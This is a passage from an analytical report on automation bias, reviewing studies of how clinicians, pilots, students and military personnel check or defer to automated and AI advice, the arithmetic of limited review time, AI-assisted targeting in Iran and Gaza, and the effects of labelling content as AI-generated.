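The Patriot crews knew that a computer had classified the aircraft, so the shootdowns fit the pattern in the experiments. They are weaker evidence for it, though, because there is no comparable group of crews without the software, and investigators identified other causes, including problems with identifying friendly aircraft and with the crews' training. The crews also had very little time and little evidence from outside the Patriot system. The students in Skitka's experiment failed to use the reliable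 gauges in front of them, but a Patriot crew may have had nothing equally good to check, and telling them more about the source of the classification would not have changed that.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls automation bias a significant challenge in national security and military operations. That seems right, but the best controlled evidence still comes from students, pilots and, above all, clinicians. Applying it to intelligence analysts requires some guesswork about how similar their work is to that of the people studied.

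### Experienced radiologists

Radiologists are a useful comparison because they often have the evidence on their own screen. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a measure of how suspicious the findings look. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, so that the radiologists would learn to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

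*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

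A hospital can't use these figures to predict how often its radiologists will be misled, because the system was wrong in 30% of the later cases, and a product with that error rate would be hard to sell. A system in ordinary use should make far fewer wrong suggestions and so do less harm overall. But radiologists who saw an error only once a week would have less reason to be on their guard.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found that false positives from AI swayed less experienced readers but not very experienced ones. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless feature, such as a widened vessel, as an aneurysm. On the scans with these false positives, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced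 readers did so in 18 readings without AI and 14 with it, and very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way.

Thirty readings per group are too few to show that false aneurysm findings don't mislead experts. Experts may also find a false aneurysm easier to reject than a wrong BI-RADS category on a mammogram. A specialist who knows the harmless variants of a vessel can recognise one and dismiss the AI's finding. But choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of judgement, so a suggestion can change a reader's choice even when they have overlooked nothing.

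This helps to explain why the airline pilots did so badly despite their training. Expertise helps people interpret the evidence they look at, but it does much less to make them look. Experts are busy too, and they have usually seen the automation be right more often than trainees have. This gives them better grounds for trusting it, so they may check it less.

### Wrong advice from language models

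A language model usually explains its advice in fluent sentences, whereas the older aids gave a short message or a number. The explanation could make wrong advice more persuasive, but it could also help a knowledgeable reader notice the error, because a bad argument is easier to fault than an answer given without reasons.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, set up a randomised trial to measure automation bias in AI-trained physicians, who could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received error-free recommendations for six written cases, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. The resulting preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports average diagnostic accuracy of about 85% in the error-free group and 73% in the other. If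 the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss of accuracy on those cases was roughly twice the overall difference.

These physicians knew the advice came from a machine, had learned about its weaknesses and did not have to use it. They resemble the readers that designers of AI labels have in mind, yet wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. The trial had only a few dozen doctors working on written cases, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

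In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used errors that a model had made by itself. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered questions alone, then saw the model's answers with cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

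In 48 cases, the physician began with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. These cases matter most for automation bias, and the physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of them (about 35%), nearly always when they thought a cited source supported the model. Chanda and colleagues argue that this isn't the classic pattern of automation bias, in which people would almost never resist wrong advice. That standard seems too strict, since even Skitka's students resisted about a third of the wrong instructions. But the physicians didn't always defer to the model. Committing to an answer before seeing the model's may have helped them resist, though the study had no group that saw the model's answer first.

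Other recent results are harder to interpret. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians who received biased answers from a model often gave the same diagnosis as before or a worse one. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to nearly 5,900, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The study also groups unchanged diagnoses with worse ones, but a physician who ignores bad advice and keeps their own diagnosis hasn't been misled. The physicians tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, which suggests they had some sense that something was wrong.

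People also fail to use good advice from language models. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 did not reason statistically significantly better than physicians with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own. At least some physicians must have ignored or overruled correct answers.

### Compared with what?

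The mammography results may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion. Right suggestions help inexperienced radiologists, so there would be a gap even if wrong suggestions had no influence. If these radiologists would rate 60% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, a right suggestion adds about 20 percentage points and a wrong one takes away about 40, so a third of the 60-point gap comes from the help that right suggestions give. The physicians' trial with ChatGPT-4o has the same limitation, since both of its groups received advice.

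Wrong advice still does harm when compared with no advice, which is the fairer comparison. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians diagnosed about 73% correctly without AI and about 62% with a systematically biased model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The aneurysm study also compared readings with and without AI and found a large effect on inexperienced readers.

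Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt pooled results of this kind in *Automation Bias* (2012), a systematic review that centred on clinical decision support. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11 to 44%). This is a relative increase, so if clinicians would get 30 cases in 100 wrong by themselves, wrong advice would raise that to about 38. The estimate is much smaller than the mammography figures and probably a better guide to the older clinical systems. The review predates language models, so it doesn't show how persuasive their wrong answers are.

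### Is it irrational to follow a good aid?

Some critics object that following a usually correct aid is often sensible, and that researchers call it a bias only because they have arranged for the aid to fail. Skitka's results partly support this objection. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, and students without it to 83.68. The aid's correct announcements added about eleven correct responses, while its mistakes took away about six.

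The aid improved accuracy by about 13 percentage points on events where it was right and reduced it by about 52 points on events where it was wrong. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the aid would improve overall accuracy as long as it was wrong on fewer than about 20% of events. The 20% figure is rough, partly because the scoring was more lenient for unannounced events, where any button press counted as noticing.

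In some jobs, the best policy is not to intervene. US Navy F/A-18 pilots, for example, are told to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the angle more reliably than they can (Kahn, 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*). In some recent medical evidence, wrong advice also did little damage overall. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial, pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's reading in 0.6% of observations, and only 0.2% met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

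That 0.2% is a share of all observations, including the many where the AI was right. It shows that the tool was safe on average in this trial, but not how often pathologists rejected its advice when it was wrong. If the AI had been wrong in 1% of observations, they would have adopted a fifth of its errors and done worse as a result.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection more precisely in 2000. A person with several things to watch can't watch all of them continuously, and even the best schedule of checks will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would have to work out how often a well-organised person should check, then show that participants checked less often.

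J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey partly met this demand in 2008. They used a simulated life-support system in which an aid diagnosed faults, and they knew which readings a person had to inspect to verify each diagnosis. Participants tended to inspect fewer readings than verification required. Knowing the required readings gives a clear standard for verifying one diagnosis, though one could still argue that verifying every diagnosis was a poor use of participants' time.

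The same argument is harder to make for Skitka's students. They had been told that the gauges were always right, and they could check them at a glance. If they had skipped the check to concentrate on the joystick, their steering should have improved, but it was not significantly better than that of students without the aid. They seem to have lost accuracy on the gauges with no measurable gain elsewhere.

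The 20% estimate also gives every event equal weight. If each error caused by a wrong message did ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the aid would have to be wrong on fewer than about 2.4% of events to be worth following as the students did. Accepting most of a good system's detections may be a good use of an analyst's time when they are of parked lorries, but it is much harder to defend when a report could lead armed personnel to board another country's ship, even if the system is equally accurate on both.

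## How much can a person check when time is short?

Even an analyst with no automation bias can check only as many items as time allows. Simple arithmetic shows roughly how low that limit can be and how much an origin label could help.

### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a reviewer receives N items, and a share p of them contain a serious error. The reviewer has time to check k items and picks them at random. If a checked item contains an error, the reviewer catches the error with probability d. On average, k × p of the checked items contain an error, so the reviewer catches k × p × d errors.

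In a hypothetical example, 200 items arrive and 5% of them (10 items) contain errors. One reviewer has an hour and needs three minutes per check, so they can check 20 items. If d, the chance of catching an error in a checked item, is 0.8, the reviewer catches 20 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.8 errors on average and misses the other 9.2.

Now suppose that AI produced half of the items, with an error rate of 8%, and people produced the other half, with an error rate of 2%. There are still 10 errors. A reviewer who uses origin labels to direct all 20 checks to AI items catches 20 × 0.08 × 0.8 = 1.28 errors on average. This is 60% more than before, with almost no extra work, but nearly nine errors still get through.

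If AI produced all 200 items, they all have the label, so the reviewer must again pick at random. The label can even make the check less effective if the reviewer is wrong about whether AI or people make more mistakes. If the two error rates were swapped, a reviewer who checked only AI items would catch 0.32 errors on average.

Ranking items by risk can help much more. If the ranking puts five of the ten errors among the 20 items the reviewer checks, the reviewer catches four of them. The ranking could use the system's confidence scores, provided that errors are more common among items with low scores, or other warning signs, such as a claim with only one source.

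| Which items the reviewer checks | Errors among the checked items | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 1 | 0.8 |
| 20 AI items, when half of all items are AI-made | 1.6 | 1.28 |
| 20 AI items, when all items are AI-made | 1 | 0.8 |
| The top 20 in a good risk ranking | 5 | 4 |
| All 200, which takes ten hours | 10 | 8 |

The benefit of an origin label is also limited by the share of items that AI produced. Even if AI made all ten errors, a label on half of the items could at most double the number of errors caught, from 0.8 to 1.6. If AI produced 90% of the items, the label could raise that number by at most 11%. An organisation that uses AI for most of its work therefore gets little help from the label in deciding what to check.

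The reviewer could also check more items less thoroughly. At one minute per check, they would get through 60 items and catch more errors than before as long as d stayed above about 0.27. That may work for errors that are visible at a glance. But if it takes two minutes to open the original intercept, a reviewer with one minute can only reread the item, which will rarely expose a plausible false claim.

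### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when q × d × L is greater than c. Here q is the chance that this particular item is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the harm that catching it would prevent, and c is the expected loss from making the check, including any harm from delay or from rejecting correct items.

In the example, checking a random item has a 4% chance of catching an error (0.05 × 0.8). If the check uses only three minutes of the reviewer's time and nothing else, it is worth making when an error would waste more than 75 minutes of someone's work. The threshold is about 47 minutes for an AI item and just over three hours for a human-made one.

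If an error would waste two hours, the reviewer should check the items labeled as AI-generated and skip the others. If it would waste only ten minutes, no item is worth checking. The reviewer should check every item if an error could kill someone. In the last two cases the label doesn't affect what is worth checking, but it can help a reviewer who is short of time decide where to start.

When there isn't time for every worthwhile check, the reviewer should begin with the items where q × d × L is largest per minute spent. The report on the Chinese cargo ship would have ranked near the top even if the chatbot were usually right, because the possible harm was large. Delay was also risky, since a ship can leave the area, but a call to the analyst takes minutes.

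### How hurried people use an aid

The arithmetic treats d as fixed, but time pressure may change how people check and how much they rely on the machine. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and those with less time depended on it more. This improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

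Time pressure can improve performance because people with plenty of time often overrule a good aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) summarises an earlier result by Rice and Keller, in which unhurried operators tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while hurried operators did as well as the aid or better. In the 2013 experiment, the benefit of time pressure was greater for targets that were hard to find, which makes sense because a person who can easily find the target has less to gain from deferring to the aid.

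In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) found no sign that hurried people depended more on an aid. They asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with either five or ten seconds per image. Participants uncovered each image bit by bit with the mouse, which let the researchers measure how much of it they searched. For half the images, an aid that was right 85% of the time put a border around the picture, green for "no threat" or red for "threat item".

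Participants who had ten seconds to search an image of a bag for weapons gave the right answer 90.4% of the time, compared with 83.7% for those who had five. Most of the difference came from missed weapons. Hurried participants searched less of the image before they declared a bag safe. Part of the rise in misses may be due to the experiment's rules, which counted a late answer as "no threat".

Time pressure hurt performance about equally with and without the aid. Participants were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), so they had little reason to follow it more when rushed. Rieger and colleagues note that the earlier experiments had much tighter time limits, which might have forced people to rely on the aid. The results are compatible if people rely on an aid mainly when they have too little time to do the task themselves.

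In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues measured over-reliance more directly. Participants used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers created time pressure with on-screen timers, one of which suggested a limit of 60 seconds per patient.

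In an experiment with 316 people, some participants saw an AI's recommendation before answering. They accepted 41% of its inferior or wrong recommendations without timers and 59% with timers. Timers cut their average time per patient from 76 to 41 seconds, but their accuracy score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. Among participants without AI, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Time pressure therefore made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes, but it also made the AI more useful to them.

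An earlier experiment found no significant increase in over-reliance among 159 people, who each alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. People who had worked with a timer tended to keep hurrying after it disappeared. If operators do the same, they might keep checking too quickly after an emergency ends.

### Experts under time pressure

Professionals might cope better with time pressure than volunteers solving puzzles. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a real AI system whose estimates were poor for about half of the images. They judged half of the images under a time limit.

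In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. An answer counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing. The time limit didn't make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate because the experts moved closer to the AI's figure. No group repeated the estimates without AI, so some switches may be ordinary inconsistency. The 7% also understates how often the experts followed wrong advice, because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right.

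The AI still improved the experts' average performance and reduced the harm from haste. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also reports a benefit in emergency medicine. Thirty-five medical providers had limited time to decide whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. With an AI summary and recommendation, they made more correct decisions than with no AI and took no longer, even though the recommendation was sometimes wrong. A summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions.

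In that experiment the recommendation came at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed a view. The order affects how much people rely on the AI, judging from two other experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues describe. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start, and those with less time stayed closer to it when it was wrong. Cao and colleagues asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, and those with less time were less likely to switch to the AI's answer. Haste seems to make people stick with whichever answer came first, so it can cause over-reliance when the AI answers first and under-reliance when the person does.

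Giving people more time may not be enough to help them tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who deliberated longer more often kept their own answer when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. This is a correlation, and people may have taken longer over cases they already doubted. Still, it is a reason to measure both kinds of error before concluding that slower review is better.

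### Long shifts and rare errors

People also get worse at watching for rare events as time passes, even without a deadline. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s, in research prompted by radar operators who missed submarines. His participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and pressed a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. They still disagree about whether it happens because sustained attention tires people out or because the task is so dull that their minds wander.

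An analyst reviewing detections has more to do than Mackworth's participants, so the decline may be smaller or slower. But the analyst probably still pays less attention to the two hundredth nearly identical picture of a car park than to the tenth, so the value of d at the start of a shift may be too optimistic for the rest of it.

Rarity also lowers d. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in simulated X-ray images of bags. When half of the bags contained a tool, participants missed about 7% of the tools, but when only 1% did, they missed about 30%. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to require stronger evidence before they report a find. Rieger and colleagues saw both tendencies in participants under time pressure, so people may miss more errors when they are hurried and errors are rare than under either condition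 alone.

Some of these misses may be accidental key presses. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let participants correct their last answer, most of the effect of rarity disappeared. But Karla Evans and colleagues also found the effect in a hospital. They added mammograms with known cancers to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed about 30% of those cancers. The radiologists missed about 12% of the same cancers in a test where half of the cases were positive.

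A better AI system can therefore make people worse at checking it, because they have fewer errors to find. Suppose a reviewer checks all 1,000 items that a system produces. If the error rate is 5% and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors (d = 0.8), 10 errors get through. If an update cuts the error rate to 4% but d drops to 0.7, 12 get through and the organisation is slightly worse off. If the update cuts the error rate to 1%, only 5 get through even if d drops to 0.5.

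A large improvement in the system is usually worth some loss of vigilance, but a small one may not be. When a reviewer can check only a tenth of the items, d matters much less, because most errors are in items nobody opens.

The experiments on AI advice probably make people look more alert than they would be at work, because the errors were so frequent. The luggage aid was wrong for 15% of the images, and the alien-medicine AI gave a less than ideal answer 40% of the time. An organisation that estimates d from a test with this many errors will overestimate how much its reviewers catch in practice.

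### The pace of strikes on Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. Pentagon officials said US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The Washington Times (2026). Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in those 24 hours.

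A target can be generated long before it is struck. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the campaign followed "months and in some cases years" of planning against this set of targets, as quoted in IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Staff may have examined many of the targets well before the war, and the software may mainly have put them in order. But an early check can become outdated if a building's use changes before the strike.

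The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, stated in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in four days, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. We can't tell from this whether AI found the targets, ranked them, or matched weapons to targets that people had chosen. Admiral Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that humans always make the final decision and that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, DefenseScoop reported. He did not name any system.

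The first day was also unusually busy. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets struck, or roughly 460 a day, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) gives more than 11,000, or about 380 a day.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but each check could have taken longer because many people can work at once. At three minutes per check, 1,000 targets take 50 hours of work, which requires just over two people working at any given time. At an hour per check, it requires about 42. A force of this size could provide that many reviewers, but no public source gives the number of reviewers or the time they spent.

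A faster pace would be much harder to staff. Kane and Chaudhry report that intelligence officials have set a goal of using Maven to make 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, spending three minutes on each check would take 50 reviewers working without a break, and spending an hour on each would take 1,000. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process. The military could do this for a few hundred targets a day, but it is hard to see how it could for 1,000 an hour.

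Faster checks could help when time is short. *Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Dorsey, cites a Pentagon claim that new tools, including an AI assistant, cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified the claim. If it is right, a reviewer could check about 33 times as many targets in the same time, but would catch 33 times as many errors only if d stayed the same. A check that relies on an AI assistant may also no longer count as independent verification.

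Maven's error rate during the Iran campaign is also unknown, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They report that in Army tests, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are old, and a misidentified object doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong strike, because human review or other sources can correct the error. Without the error rate for the campaign and the time spent on checks, the tempo figures can't show how many errors reviewers caught or missed.

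### The 20-second claim in Gaza

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, relying on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described a system called Lavender that had marked some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers put its error rate at about 10% and said that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to make sure that it was a man. The Israeli military disputes the account. The check the officers described would catch almost no cases in which the system had mistaken a male civilian for a militant, so its d for the most important error would be close to zero.

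The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently check whether each target meets the legal definitions. Public records do not establish which account is right.

Even if the officers described their own work accurately, 20 seconds may not have been typical of all reviewers, and it doesn't include any earlier work by others on the same target. The 37,000 figure is the number of people the system marked, not the number attacked, so multiplying it by the 10% error rate doesn't give the number of wrongful strikes.

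Volume alone probably did not force reviewers to be so quick, either. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 people takes about 206 hours. Three minutes each would take 1,850 hours, which ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts could complete in a little over three weeks. Three minutes might still be far too short to establish whether someone is a militant. But if the magazine's account is right, the 20-second reviews probably had more to do with commanders' decisions about pace and staffing than with a shortage of hours.

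## Does telling people that information came from AI change how they judge it?

Some researchers have tried to isolate the effect of knowing that advice came from a machine, which the experiments on automation bias can't do. They give everyone identical content, tell some people that it came from AI and others that it came from a person, and sometimes tell a third group nothing.

Experiments on AI labels can measure trust, which is how readily people believe or follow the content, and discernment, which is how well they tell correct items from incorrect ones. A label can change trust greatly without affecting discernment.

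### Trust and discernment in numbers

Suppose an analyst reads 200 reports, 100 right and 100 wrong. The table shows how two hypothetical labels might change what the analyst accepts. A mistake is accepting a wrong report or rejecting a right one.

| | Right reports accepted | Wrong reports accepted | Difference | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| A label that lowers trust equally | 60 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
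| A label that improves discernment | 78 | 15 | 63 | 37 |

With the first label, the analyst accepts half as many wrong reports but also rejects 20 more right ones, so they make as many mistakes as before and are no better at telling right reports from wrong ones.

Distrusting right and wrong reports equally does worse when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 reports are wrong and the analyst accepts reports at the rates in the table, the first label makes the analyst reject 10 more wrong reports and 190 more right ones. That may still be worthwhile when an error is as dangerous as the one about the Chinese cargo ship. But the organisation could get the same result by telling the analyst to be more suspicious of everything.

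### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task to compare advice from AI with advice from people. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could then change their answer.

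The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether the team member had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. The wording was otherwise identical.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, most often when the advice came from the well-tested human analyst. But when the source was still in training, they changed their answer more often after advice from the AI than from the human. Labeling the source as AI therefore raised or lowered trust depending on what else people knew about it. The differences were small. In the AI rounds, describing the algorithm as well tested made people less than two percentage points more likely to change their answer.

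Responses to AI advice also varied with people's background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index, and estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with moderate scores and 16% for those with the highest. The researchers did not assign these backgrounds at random, so other differences between the groups may explain the pattern. But it suggests that the same label could make one reader more trusting and another more sceptical.

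These figures measure trust in the advice, because a change of answer counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong. Many participants also had little ability to judge the advice for themselves. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing.

### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

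The cadets changed their answer 6.5% of the time after advice from AI and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst, a difference that could easily be chance. They were influenced more by how well the source had been tested, changing their answer 8.5% of the time for a well-tested source and 4.6% for one still in training. A summary table in the same paper gives higher overall rates, so these comparisons are more reliable than the rates themselves. Among the matched members of the public, neither the source nor its testing made a significant difference.

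The cadets were also less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. In an easy round, the researchers' model predicts that a cadet would do so 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a member of the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, though they acknowledge they can't prove it.

A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the matched public, and a person who can see that an aircraft is hostile has less need for advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later.

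The paper reports that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably don't measure rejection. The cadets played 1,180 easy rounds, and AI gave advice in about 44% of rounds, so roughly 520 easy rounds would have had AI advice. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly all of these rounds, even those where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

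The analysis of right and wrong advice covers only the AI rounds, so it doesn't show whether cadets would have been better or worse at spotting the same errors from a human analyst.

### The Australian Army experiments

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI input affects decisions to shoot. In the study, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner protecting colleagues with a remotely controlled weapon. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared with a rifle, a handheld gun, a camera or a phone. The correct decision was to shoot only if the stranger was armed.

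Some clips had boxes and captions that imitated the output of an object-recognition system, and some of the captions were wrong. The captions were the AI information itself, not labels saying that information came from AI. The experiment compares AI input with no AI input, so it can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of knowing its source.

The captions made no statistically significant difference. In the first round, with 54 participants and clear footage, 78.6% of decisions were correct with correct captions, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they blurred it and recruited another 27 participants. This time 69.4% of decisions were correct with correct captions, 66.7% with none and 72.2% with wrong ones. The researchers present these percentages as results for one of their two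 sets of clips, but the average of the percentages matches the accuracy for both sets combined.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, offer two explanations. The briefing had warned participants that captions could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the AI entirely. People also tend to prefer what they can see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar system. Both seem plausible, and the 20-second clips gave participants plenty of time to look.

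Not every clip seems to have been easy, though. For clear footage of a stranger in military clothing, the researchers' model predicts a 94% chance of a correct decision if the stranger carried a rifle, but only 32% if the stranger carried an oddly shaped camera. Participants seem to have shot the person with the camera more often than not. A correct caption could have helped most on those clips, but the researchers don't report the effect of captions on them separately.

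The experiment was also too small to rule out important effects. In one blurred scenario, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong caption and 70% with no caption, and even this 17-point difference was not statistically significant. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI captions have no effect, though it is good evidence that they don't always sway trained people.

Participants' accounts differed from their measured behaviour. In 45.2% of responses about wrong captions with blurred footage, participants reported a negative effect on their decision. Many also said they stopped trusting the AI's captions after noticing it make a mistake.

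### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

This loss of trust after an error is typical of algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) had people choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a human's. One task was to predict how well business school students would do. People who had seen the algorithm's forecasts and their results were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person who made the same mistake.

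Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people relied more on the same advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. This held when participants estimated quantities from a picture, predicted the popularity of songs, or guessed how attractive one person would find another. Researchers had expected people to resist an algorithm's advice about romance, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), the summary of a workshop where Logg's team presented its work.

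The two findings are compatible because the experiments tested different situations. Dietvorst's participants avoided the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, while Logg's generally hadn't seen how it performed. Logg and colleagues also found that participants' preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than a stranger's.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reviews evidence that experts may discount algorithmic advice more than laypeople do, and that appreciation of such advice declines as people learn more about how well each source predicts. How the experimenter describes the human source also matters. "AI" may sound impressive next to "another participant" but much less so next to "a senior analyst with 20 years' experience".

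The type of decision also matters. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes a field experiment by Luo and colleagues in which a sales chatbot sold as much as professional staff, but purchases fell when it disclosed that it was a machine. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), by contrast, people initially followed financial advice about equally often whether it came from an algorithm (57.7%) or a human adviser (56%). By the seventh day, the rate was 16 percentage points higher for the algorithm's advice.

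People are also less averse to algorithms when they keep some control. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. An analyst who can edit a chatbot's draft may therefore trust it more than an analyst who can only accept or reject it, even if the edits don't correct its errors.

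Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation describe how much people trust algorithms, and neither is always a mistake. People lose accuracy when they prefer the worse forecaster, whether human or algorithm. An organisation therefore can't predict from either theory alone whether an "AI-generated" label will help its staff. It also needs to know how reliable its system is and how much its staff already trust it.

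### Medical advice

Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same answers to medical questions, attributed to a doctor, to AI, or to a doctor using AI. People rated the answers attributed to AI as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow them. They also trusted answers attributed to a doctor using AI less than those attributed to a doctor alone. A hospital that marks a leaflet "AI-generated, reviewed by a doctor" might therefore still make some patients less willing to follow good advice.

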